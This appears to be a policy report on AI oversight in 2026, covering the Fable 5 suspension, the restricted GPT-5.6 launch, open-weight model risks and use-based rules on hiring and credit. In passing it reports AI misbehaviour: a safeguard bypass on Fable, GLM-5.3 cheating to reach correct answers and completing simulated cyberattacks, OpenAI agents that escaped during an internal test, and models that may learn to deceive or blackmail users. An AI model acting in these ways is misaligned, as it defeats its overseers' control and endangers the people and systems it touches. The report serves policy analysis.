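The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* reports that CNN learned the finding came from Amazon. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the method was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The letter gave no specific details of the government's concern, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

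Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet make safeguards impossible to bypass, and that withdrawing models over such a narrow weakness would halt nearly all new releases. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the problem is real. The US government, Britain's institute and private testers had helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch, in an effort that took thousands of hours in total. Nobody had published a standard for how much weakness was acceptable, so the testing could not settle whether the model was safe enough to sell.

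On June 26 the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations. On June 30 it withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. According to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releases of "Mythos, Fable and future models". His letter also said the company no longer needed a licence to export the two models. In a public post, Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable.

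The Center for American Progress calls the suspension a stark contradiction of the June 2 order. That overstates the legal conflict, because Section 3(c) limits only what its own section authorises and does not affect export-control law. But a company deciding whether to volunteer for a test would care more about what the government had just done to Anthropic than about the wording of that disclaimer.

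Some people suspected that the government held a grudge against Anthropic, because the Pentagon had been in a separate dispute with the company since February. The Economist thought the government's treatment of OpenAI two weeks later had eased that suspicion.

### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month and had planned an open launch. On June 26, at the government's request, it released the model to only about 20 partners. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the launch but had not expected officials to approve each customer.

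The Decoder reported that the plan came out of talks with two White House offices, and that Lutnick then personally called Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. When several parts of the government are involved, a company can't easily tell whose approval is enough.

Altman said publicly that he did not object to extensive safety testing, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." The government cleared a broad launch on July 8, twelve days after the limited one. According to DW, officials worried about both companies' models because foreign militaries or intelligence services might exploit software flaws the models could find.

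OpenAI complied without a formal order. *What Should Be Done*, an essay that the Foundation for American Innovation published the same day, called the result an involuntary licensing system whose requirements nobody knew, not even the administration. The foundation usually favours innovation over regulation, but the left-leaning Center for American Progress reached much the same view.

### What customers lost

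Anthropic said it had deployed the recalled model to hundreds of millions of people, but that figure does not measure how many relied on it or what they lost. Most could switch to Anthropic's older models or to a competitor's, such as GPT-5.5. The switch probably made little difference over 19 days to someone drafting emails.

A business that had built a product on Fable had a harder time. Suppose the 40-person hiring firm had moved its tool to Fable on June 10. Two days later it would have had to switch to another model and repeat its checks for age bias, because a different model may rank the same applicants differently. On July 1 it would have had to decide whether to switch back. Security teams that used Mythos to repair important software lost a tool that older models may not have matched.

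Cloud companies that sell several developers' models could provide good evidence on switching. Their records could show how many customers left Anthropic in June, where they went and how many returned. Complaints alone would not separate customers who lost business from those who were only annoyed.

Foreign customers learned that a decision in Washington could cut them off overnight. The Economist advised other countries to ensure their businesses could switch easily to non-American models running in non-American data centres. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* told developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls based on users' nationality. Such controls might allow a narrower shutdown next time, but people would have to prove their citizenship to use a chatbot.

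### A framework that only some companies have seen

The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but would not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold for coverage, but not the framework.

Officials went through the document with invited companies the next day. According to people briefed on the meetings, the document covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also reported that various officials, not a single office, would handle the review, and that companies would limit their own employees' access to a model during the review.

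That last rule could close part of the gap that California's law leaves for internal use. But officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch as possible, and by then employees may have been using the models for months.

The framework leaves out open-weight models, although developers cannot withdraw these models after a mistake. Open-weight developers avoid the delay, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that groups on the left and right wanted the framework published. It was still secret on October 13, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), so a company without an invitation could not prepare for a review or challenge the criteria.

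### A small centre, closer to the White House

CAISI has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its test results. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

In October the administration planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to the heads of two White House offices, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the change to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The change could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money, and the confusion over GPT-5.6 suggests that coordination did need to improve. But the change also brings the testers closer to politicians who may want a particular answer. If the centre published its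 methods and results, outsiders could at least check whether its conclusions followed from its tests.

Meanwhile, the administration has asked companies to arrange more of the checking themselves. On September 29, six of them signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The accord creates no new legal duties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies later agreed to hire the auditors by December 31, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported.

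### Proposals to make review compulsory

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. The bill would require developers to give the NSA access to covered models before release and again after substantial modifications. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

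The government would have 30 days to review a model, which could be extended by another 30, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before launching. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This is close to licensing, but it limits how long the developer has to wait. A company six months ahead of its foreign rivals could still lose a third of its lead to a 60-day review.

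Gottheimer says private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. They can still supplement its testing. Anthropic now gives three outside evaluators access to its models similar to an employee's, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

Anthropic itself chose the delay that Johnson's title refers to, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced it on November 30. The company is also limiting employees' use of the model while it strengthens the safeguards. Amodei suggested that Congress let CAISSI decide when companies must pause training or release. A rule covering all developers would stop competitors from gaining on Anthropic while it waited, so the proposal serves the company's interests as well as safety. CAISSI would need many more staff and clearer independence to make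 such decisions well.

### China's approval of public services

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, can ask for changes before it accepts the filing, so the procedure works much like a licence. By the end of 2024 the agency had accepted filings for 302 services.

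The measures do not cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore train a very capable model and use it internally without this approval. If a model escaped during an internal test, as OpenAI's did in July, a check at public release would come too late.

Chinese companies do know a good deal about the test. Technical requirements from February 2024 list 31 risks, including subversion of the state, discrimination and leaks of trade secrets. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a sample of acceptable ones. The second limit stops a company from passing with a model that refuses almost everything.

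Chinese developers can use published criteria to prepare for testing, while an American developer facing a classified benchmark has less information. But China also uses its criteria to enforce political censorship, so clear rules can help companies prepare without necessarily serving the public.

### Costs of review and costs of secrecy

Any serious system of review would have caused some of the delay in 2026, because testers need time with a finished model and engineers need time to fix the problems testers find. Anthropic's voluntary six-week delay was more than twice as long as Fable's suspension, which suggests that safety work can take weeks even without official involvement. OpenAI's month of previews ran alongside its own preparations and may have added little delay.

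The abrupt shutdown on June 12 resulted from the way the government acted. With a few days' notice, Anthropic could have warned its customers and perhaps kept some Americans connected. If the government had published a standard, the company would have known before launch what kind of weakness would count as a failure, and with a right of appeal it could have challenged the evidence. In OpenAI's case, officials could have tested GPT-5.6 for the same 12 days without approving its customers one by one.

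Such case-by-case decisions create major uncertainty for the industry, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. A company that does not know how long a review will last can't promise customers a launch date, and a small one may run out of money while it waits.

Governments have good reason to keep test questions secret, since developers could train their models to pass them and attackers could learn from them. That reason doesn't apply to deadlines, the names of the officials in charge or the grounds for refusal. But publishing these would not be enough to keep the burden of review small. If the published standard required safeguards that nobody could bypass, no current model would pass, and the losses would be far greater than those from the June suspension.

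The suspension's benefits are even harder to measure than its drawbacks. If Anthropic was right that other public models could find the same flaws, suspending Fable prevented little harm. Officials may have had stronger evidence, but they did not put it in their letter to the company.

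## Models whose weights are published

The Commerce Department could take Fable 5 away from its users in June 2026 because Anthropic ran the model on its own computers. If Anthropic had published the weights, neither it nor the government could have recalled the copies.

### What the developer gives up

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) explains that a developer can ask a download site to remove a model's files, but that anyone who already has them can keep using and sharing them. The developer also can't see what people do with those copies.

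The developer also loses most of its safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that filters and account bans depend on controlling access. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect after publication, but that people with the weights can often undo it easily. If the imaginary company published its model and then learned that criminals were using it against hospitals, it could release a safer version, but the criminals would still have the old one.

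Developers therefore have their last chance to act when they release the weights. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reported that the security firm Irregular later ran the published version through 13 simulated attack scenarios. The model refused none and completed three, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

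### What a regulator can still reach

After release, a regulator has to work through the people and companies around the model. Download sites such as Hugging Face can remove it, along with versions altered for abuse. Cloud companies that run open-weight models for customers know which models they are running and can do some of the monitoring that the developer no longer can. The 40-person hiring firm has to obey employment law whichever model it uses, and breaking into a hospital's network is a crime with or without AI. The hospital can also repair its software and keep backups, which helps even if nobody identifies the attacker.

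Download sites and cloud companies have no control over a criminal who runs the model at home. Putting pressure on these companies can also backfire. The Trump administration has considered security requirements and liability for American companies that host Chinese models, as well as sanctions on the models' developers, according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. Dean Ball, now a strategist at OpenAI, warned that scaring off the big cloud companies would drive start-ups to "sketchier providers".

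### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea of marginal risk into a six-step test. They applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Their two worked examples correspond to the hospital attack and the sexual image of a colleague.

| Step | Finding software flaws to attack | Making sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who would do what? | Hackers, small groups or states search for a way in | Individuals and online groups alter photographs, often of people they know |
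| 2. What is the risk already? | Attackers have long had automated search tools | Photo editors and face-swapping tools exist; one bot made over 100,000 images |
| 3. What defences exist? | Layers of security, and rewards for reporting flaws | Large platforms can remove images; smaller and encrypted ones may not |
| 4. What do open models add? | No known successful use by early 2024 | Easy-to-use versions tuned to depict one person, with documented victims |
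| 5. Can defences improve? | Yes, since defenders can use the same models | With difficulty, since the models run on a phone or laptop |
| 6. What does the answer assume? | Defenders keep better access to the best tools | Models already released stay in circulation |

In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for finding software flaws and considerable for sexual images.

Their answer on hacking is now out of date. In July 2026 the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before its weights were due to be published. In one of ten attempts, K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, according to the institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result applies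 mainly to small and poorly protected organisations. The best American models did much better, but the testers had switched off those models' safeguards. A criminal who pays for the public version of one of them gets less help than its score suggests, while K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

GLM-5.3 appeared a month later. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reported that in Anthropic's tests it roughly matched the company's restricted Mythos Preview model on one measure of hacking skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. The marginal risk from open-weight models is therefore no longer clearly low, especially for a hospital that is slow to install updates. But these tests measure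 only the model's ability, so they do not show how many criminals have used it.

Limiting new releases could do more to prevent hacking than to prevent abusive sexual images. Models that can make sexual images are already on people's laptops, so withholding the next one would protect few victims. Governments can do more by acting against the apps, the model versions built for abuse and the sites that spread the images. The most capable models for hacking are still closed, so publishing one would change what criminals can do.

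Kapoor and colleagues note that the test does not weigh a model's risks against its benefits or cover dangers nobody has thought of. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison on release day cannot determine how much harm will follow, because people may weaken the model's protections later.

### How far open models trail closed ones

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka measured the gap between open-weight and closed models on December 3, 2026, using an index that combines many tests. For each leading open-weight model, he looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

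Other measures give longer gaps. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests may be the better guide. The gap may be growing. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months, because Chinese developers have less access to advanced chips and American developers have made their models harder to distil.

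If Congress stopped American companies from publishing weights, the most capable open-weight model would still be available, because it is Chinese. The Economist argues that if Congress instead banned Chinese models, their developers could survive on their huge home market, while the many American firms and researchers who rely on the models would lose them.

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points. One such point is the supply of chips, which a developer needs before it has any weights to publish. Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases because it lacks advanced chips. The months gained help mainly if defenders use them. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which people with access to the best closed models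 can repair software before similar abilities spread without safeguards.

On October 16, China proposed requiring export licences for the weights of models that took at least 10^26 operations to train, have at least two trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten on any of several measures, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The draft exempts technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to publish quickly. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, less than three weeks after the proposal. If the final rules treat free publication as an export, Chinese officials will have more control than any Western legislature over which open-weight models are available worldwide.

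### What users gain

The clearest benefit of publishing weights is lower cost, though this helps attackers as well as businesses. In July an average task in one set of tests cost $0.04 with DeepSeek's best model, $0.95 with Kimi K3 and $2.75 with Fable, according to Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. Competition between the companies that host these models explains part of the difference. DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for one of its models, while another company ran the same model for $0.18.

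Many customers have switched to Chinese models, which handled about 61 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in mid-2026, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Their share is probably smaller elsewhere, because OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who shop around. Closed models, however, earned 96 percent of the model revenue on OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

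Open weights can also protect privacy. The hiring firm could run a model on its own server and keep job applications there, and no government could switch the model off, as happened with Fable. But the firm could not run the best model itself. A report by Mozilla, which promotes open models, lists 64 or more specialised chips for Kimi K3 and describes it as open but not runnable by most who have it. On one index, the best open-weight model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the leader. If the firm rents a larger model from a cloud company, the applications go to that company.

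Published weights let researchers study a model's inner workings and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same version. Irregular and Anthropic could both examine GLM-5.3 in detail after its release, whereas outside testers of a closed model depend on the access its developer allows. But Kapoor and colleagues note that tracing a model's bias to its source also requires the training data, which most developers keep private.

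Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face used them to fight off OpenAI's escaped agents in July, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### How current laws treat open weights

The EU exempts some open-weight models from part of Article 53. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and basic information about the model under a free and open-source licence, which under the Commission's guidelines cannot forbid commercial use. An exempt developer does not have to provide either kind of documentation, but still needs a copyright policy and a training-data summary. The exemption makes sense for a university group that gives a small model away, but it can hurt the hiring firm, which cannot tell from the weights which languages the developer tested.

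The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the imaginary company would keep all its duties if it published its model. It would need to do most of the work before release, because afterwards it could not fix copies that others had downloaded and might never hear about incidents. The newcomer's smaller model could keep the exemption unless the Commission designated it as having systemic risk.

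Models fall on both sides of the 10^25-operation threshold. ChinaTalk estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, a leading open-weight model from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24.

Maldonado's comparison of the American state laws, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, lists no exception for open weights. An American company that published a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have the same duties as one that kept its model closed. But according to ChinaTalk, as of October 20 no released Chinese model had an estimated training total that high, so these laws don't cover the leading open-weight models.

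### Should open-weight models face special limits?

Supporters of limits argue that governments should demand more evidence before a model's weights are published, because nobody can undo a release. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants mandatory government reviews for both open and closed models, according to *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* in The Straits Times.

Opponents reply that one country's limits would mostly restrain its own developers, and that the companies warning about open models lose customers to them. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute accepts that many of the safety concerns are sincere but says the companies are commercially vulnerable. This commercial motive is a reason to check Anthropic's findings about GLM-5.3. The tests by Irregular and Epoch AI also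 found the model unusually capable at hacking. Anthropic itself opposes a blanket ban, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

Opponents of special limits point to what users would lose. By August 3, more than 270 organisations had signed a letter against premature restrictions, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that government control over how the industry develops is a greater risk than open models. American courts might also object to limits on free-speech grounds. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

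Many of the letter's signers have their own interests, since companies such as Microsoft and Google sell access to open-weight models, as The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out. A better answer to their argument is that most of the benefits do not depend on the newest and most capable models. The hiring firm, for example, can rank applications with a year-old model. A narrow limit could exempt such models and apply only to releases that add a serious new danger.

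The two sides would then have to agree on what to compare the release with. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reserves its strictest checks for open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones. None of the models Raschka measured does, so those checks would not have applied to GLM-5.3. But GLM-5.3 was clearly better at hacking than the open-weight models criminals could already download. This second comparison matters more to a hospital, because criminals cannot remove a closed model's safeguards as easily. A short, fixed delay for such releases, like the two weeks Z.ai chose for itself, would inconvenience users little and give defenders some time to prepare. However, an American or European law could not easily impose one on a Chinese developer.

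## Rules on high-stakes uses such as hiring, credit and health

A legislature in Denver or Brussels can tell a local employer how to treat job applicants, even though it cannot easily control what a Chinese developer publishes. Rules on use apply whichever model the employer's software runs on.

### The case for regulating uses

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made much of the argument for this approach in *AI safety is not a model property* (Normal Tech, March 2024). They argue that a model usually lacks the information to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. A phishing email reads like any other email because the harm lies in the attachment or linked web page, which the model has no access to. To reliably refuse phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails. They would instead put the main defences where attacks arrive, for instance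 in email scanners. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) also favours defences outside the model.

Whether a hiring tool is fair or lawful also depends on the job. A tool that favours people who can lift 30 kilograms may be fair for a warehouse job but unlawful for a call centre job, and no test of the underlying model could distinguish the two cases. Safety engineers have long assessed systems in the context of their use. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads and weather, whereas work on frontier models typically looks at dangers that do not depend on one application.

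Rules on use can also rely on officials who already know the field, such as bank supervisors for lending and health regulators for hospitals. Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* gives the example of HIPAA, the American health privacy law, which is older than most medical algorithms but still governs how they handle patients' data. However, HIPAA does little to establish whether an algorithm's diagnosis is right.

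Rules on high-stakes uses would leave developers free to experiment. Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who warns that if the makers of general-purpose tools were liable for every misuse, only big companies with large legal teams could make them. Howard would regulate applications in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI start-ups and so has a financial interest in how AI is regulated, argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that the law punishes people who attack others with hammers without dictating how to make hammers. This comparison assumes that a model is more like a hammer than like a car or a medicine, whose manufacture governments do regulate.

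Narayanan and Kapoor make a narrower claim than some who share their conclusion. They write mainly about misuse and say their argument applies less strongly to bias and accidents. They accept that a model should refuse to produce child sexual abuse material, which is harmful in any context. They also think developers morally should bear some of the cost of harmful uses. In a reply titled *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) agrees with many of their points but argues that some safety measures do belong in the model, and that the skill lies in choosing the right stage for each measure.

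### What Europe will ask of the hiring firm

Suppose an employer receives 400 applications for one job. The 40-person firm's tool ranks them, and the recruiters interview the top 20.

Under the EU's AI Act, a firm must first classify its product. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. A firm can claim an exemption by arguing that its tool performs only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting files by date, but it must record its reasoning and register the tool in an EU database. The exemption never applies to tools that profile people, for example by ranking applicants on how well they are likely to perform.

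Before selling the tool, the firm must set up a process for managing risks, examine its data for bias, write technical documentation and make sure a person can oversee and override the tool. For hiring tools, the firm assesses its own compliance, without an outside inspector. The employer has to assign trained staff to oversee the tool, keep its logs, and tell applicants and workers' representatives about it. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain the tool's role in the decision.

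The Act also requires some users to write an impact assessment, which describes whom a system could harm and what the user will do about it. These users include public bodies and companies that score people's credit or price their life or health insurance. Ordinary private employers do not have to write one. The Act does not give applicants a general right to have a human reconsider a decision, but EU data protection law gives them that right when a machine decides alone.

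### Why the EU postponed these duties

The duties were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but an amending law known as the AI Omnibus took effect six days earlier and postponed them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the new date at December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and at August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

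According to the regulation, the rules were postponed because the authorities were late in preparing for them. The technical standards setting out how companies should comply were not ready, and several countries had not set up the bodies that would supervise those companies. Without standards, the hiring firm would have had to pay lawyers to guess how much testing was enough. The firm now avoids that expense, but for 16 more months applicants must rely on older laws against discrimination and misuse of personal data.

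If the firm sells the first copy of its tool before December 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new duties, until it makes a significant change. This protects companies from rebuilding products they sold lawfully, but it also gives the firm a reason to leave a flawed tool unchanged. A firm that regularly moves to newer models will probably lose the exemption quickly.

The Omnibus made compliance easier in other ways. All small and medium-sized companies can now use a simplified quality management system, which the Act had reserved for the very smallest. Employers as well as toolmakers may now process sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, where they strictly need it to find and correct bias. Before, an employer that collected this data to check its tool for racial bias might have broken privacy law.

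South Korea started earlier, with much lighter penalties. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, covers "high-impact" AI, including systems for hiring and loan decisions. Companies that develop such systems or offer services with them must manage risks, provide human supervision, tell users in advance that such AI is being used, and be able to explain the results as far as is technically possible. The largest fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised at least a year without fines. The EU's maximum fine for breaking its high-risk rules is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

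### What Colorado removed

In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI, SB 24-205, but the law never took effect. It would have required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment that results from an AI system. Those businesses would also have had to run risk management programmes, assess each system's impact every year and report any discrimination they discovered to the state Attorney General.

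Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's 2024 AI law but worried that it could hamper the state's AI industry, according to HR Dive, and the legislature delayed it from February to June 2026. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes a working group, convened by Polis, that negotiated a replacement under federal pressure. Elon Musk's xAI sued, arguing that the law was too vague and violated free speech by making AI systems conform to the state's views. The Justice Department joined the suit, arguing that a duty to reduce algorithmic discrimination itself violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). The law's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, also had second thoughts, telling CBS News that "it was pretty aggressive" in *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation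 bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 14, 2026. It drops the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026), as well as the risk programmes and yearly assessments (Mondaq, *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*, 2026). The remaining provisions are mostly rights for the person affected.

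The new law covers a tool if its output is more than a trivial factor in an important decision and affects the outcome. Ranking counts, so the hiring tool is covered. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the process would run as follows from January 1, 2027:

1. The hiring firm gives the employer a description of the tool's intended uses, known limits and types of training data, with instructions for human review.
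2. The employer tells applicants, for example through a link beside the job advertisement, that it uses the tool.
3. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, the employer describes the decision and the tool's part in it in plain language, and explains how to find out more.
4. The applicant can correct false personal data, such as a wrong employment date, but not the tool's score or opinion.
5. The applicant can ask for a review by a trained person who has the power to change the decision and does not simply defer to the tool.

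The employer has to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If one in 20 of the 380 applicants who got no interview asked for a review, and each review took half an hour, the employer would spend nine and a half hours on that vacancy. It may refuse, but rules the state adopted on November 19 require it to support the refusal with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The relevant factors include the cost, the possible harm to the applicant and whether qualified staff are available.

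These rights work best for correcting an error in one person's file. They work badly for the age bias in the hiring tool, because an older applicant and the person who reviews her rejection see only that one case. The pattern appears only when someone compares many applications, which was the purpose of the yearly assessment. Colorado's ordinary discrimination law still applies, and fear of a lawsuit may persuade the firm or the employer to make the comparison, but the new law does not require either to do so.

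Enforcement is also uncertain. Only the Attorney General can enforce the new duties, and must usually give a company 60 days to fix a problem first. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. In the xAI case, the state agreed not to enforce either law for now. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) says that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules, or until about December 17, to ask the court to block the new law, and that the state must then wait until 14 days after the court rules before enforcing it. Because the new law has no duty to prevent discrimination, the Justice Department's main argument no longer seems to apply, though xAI could still object to compulsory disclosures.

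### The job advertisement problem

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate the largest AI companies than models or uses. They argue that rules on use can burden far more businesses than rules on models. A law on frontier models might cover five to ten American companies, while a law on hiring tools could cover almost any employer.

Their main example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas considered until March 2025. It would have required developers, distributors and business users of an AI system to write a risk management plan and an impact assessment for each use that could materially affect a person's access to work, credit, healthcare and other services. The bill defined "decision" so broadly that the term included the small choices leading up to the final one.

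When a business advertises a job on social media, the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement and therefore who can apply. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that, under the bill's wording, the business might have had to write both documents just for posting the advertisement. The same could have been true if it had used a language model to draft the job description. A judge might have rejected this reading as absurd, but a careful company would not have wanted to depend on that.

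Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the business in their example as small, but by their own account the bill exempted business users that count as small under federal rules. The example better fits a mid-sized company, which would still have had to answer technical questions about a social media algorithm it had never seen.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that if every use needs an assessment, a company's senior managers will probably take control of all its AI projects, and employees will stop experimenting. They cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that countries gain most from a general-purpose technology when many people experiment with it. A legislature that lists acceptable uses may also write today's practices into law and unintentionally forbid better ones.

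Their last objection, about safety, is that a model may learn to deceive people during training, before anyone uses it, and its users will usually be unable to detect this. It makes little sense to hold employers responsible for preventing a model from blackmailing them. Rules on use are therefore a poor substitute for rules on frontier developers, even if they work well for hiring and lending.

### Narrower definitions

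Supporters of rules on use can reply that HB 1709 was badly drafted and that legislators can fix this. Texas dropped the bill and in June 2025 passed a much narrower law, HB 149, which prohibits building or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Colorado's new law deals with the job advertisement almost directly, because it excludes advertising from the decisions it covers and exempts tools that people use only to draft, translate or summarise text for human review.

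The European and Colorado laws now treat common uses as follows.

| Use of AI | EU AI Act | Colorado, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a job advertisement | Not high-risk | Excluded |
| Choosing which people see it | High-risk from December 2027 | Excluded |
| Ranking applicants | High-risk from December 2027 | Covered |
| Deciding who gets a loan | High-risk from December 2027 | Covered, but notices under federal credit law can count |
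| Pricing health insurance | High-risk from December 2027 | Insurers that follow the state's existing rules on algorithms comply automatically |
| Running a medical device | High-risk from August 2028 if the device needs outside approval | Exempt if federal regulators oversee it |

Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is still partly relevant in Europe, where the AI Act names targeted job advertisements as a high-risk use. Including them makes sense because a platform that shows a job mainly to young people can exclude older people before any applicants are ranked. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) argues more generally that rules should address the whole chain of risk in a use, not only the AI system.

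EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* criticises the state's AI law for exempting many of the organisations most likely to automate important decisions. Hospitals, for example, have to follow the main rules only when they hire, though they must give patients a general notice and explain automated decisions about financial help. The law lists essential government services among the areas it covers, but the state's lawyers said in October that it does not apply to state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026).

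General-purpose chatbots are a harder case. Colorado's law excludes a chatbot if nobody markets or intends it for important decisions and its terms forbid that use. A recruiter could still paste all 400 applications into such a chatbot and ask for the best 20. The law would then probably cover the chatbot, because the recruiter intends it for a hiring decision, but the employer may not know about this use, and no hiring firm is involved to supply the documents.

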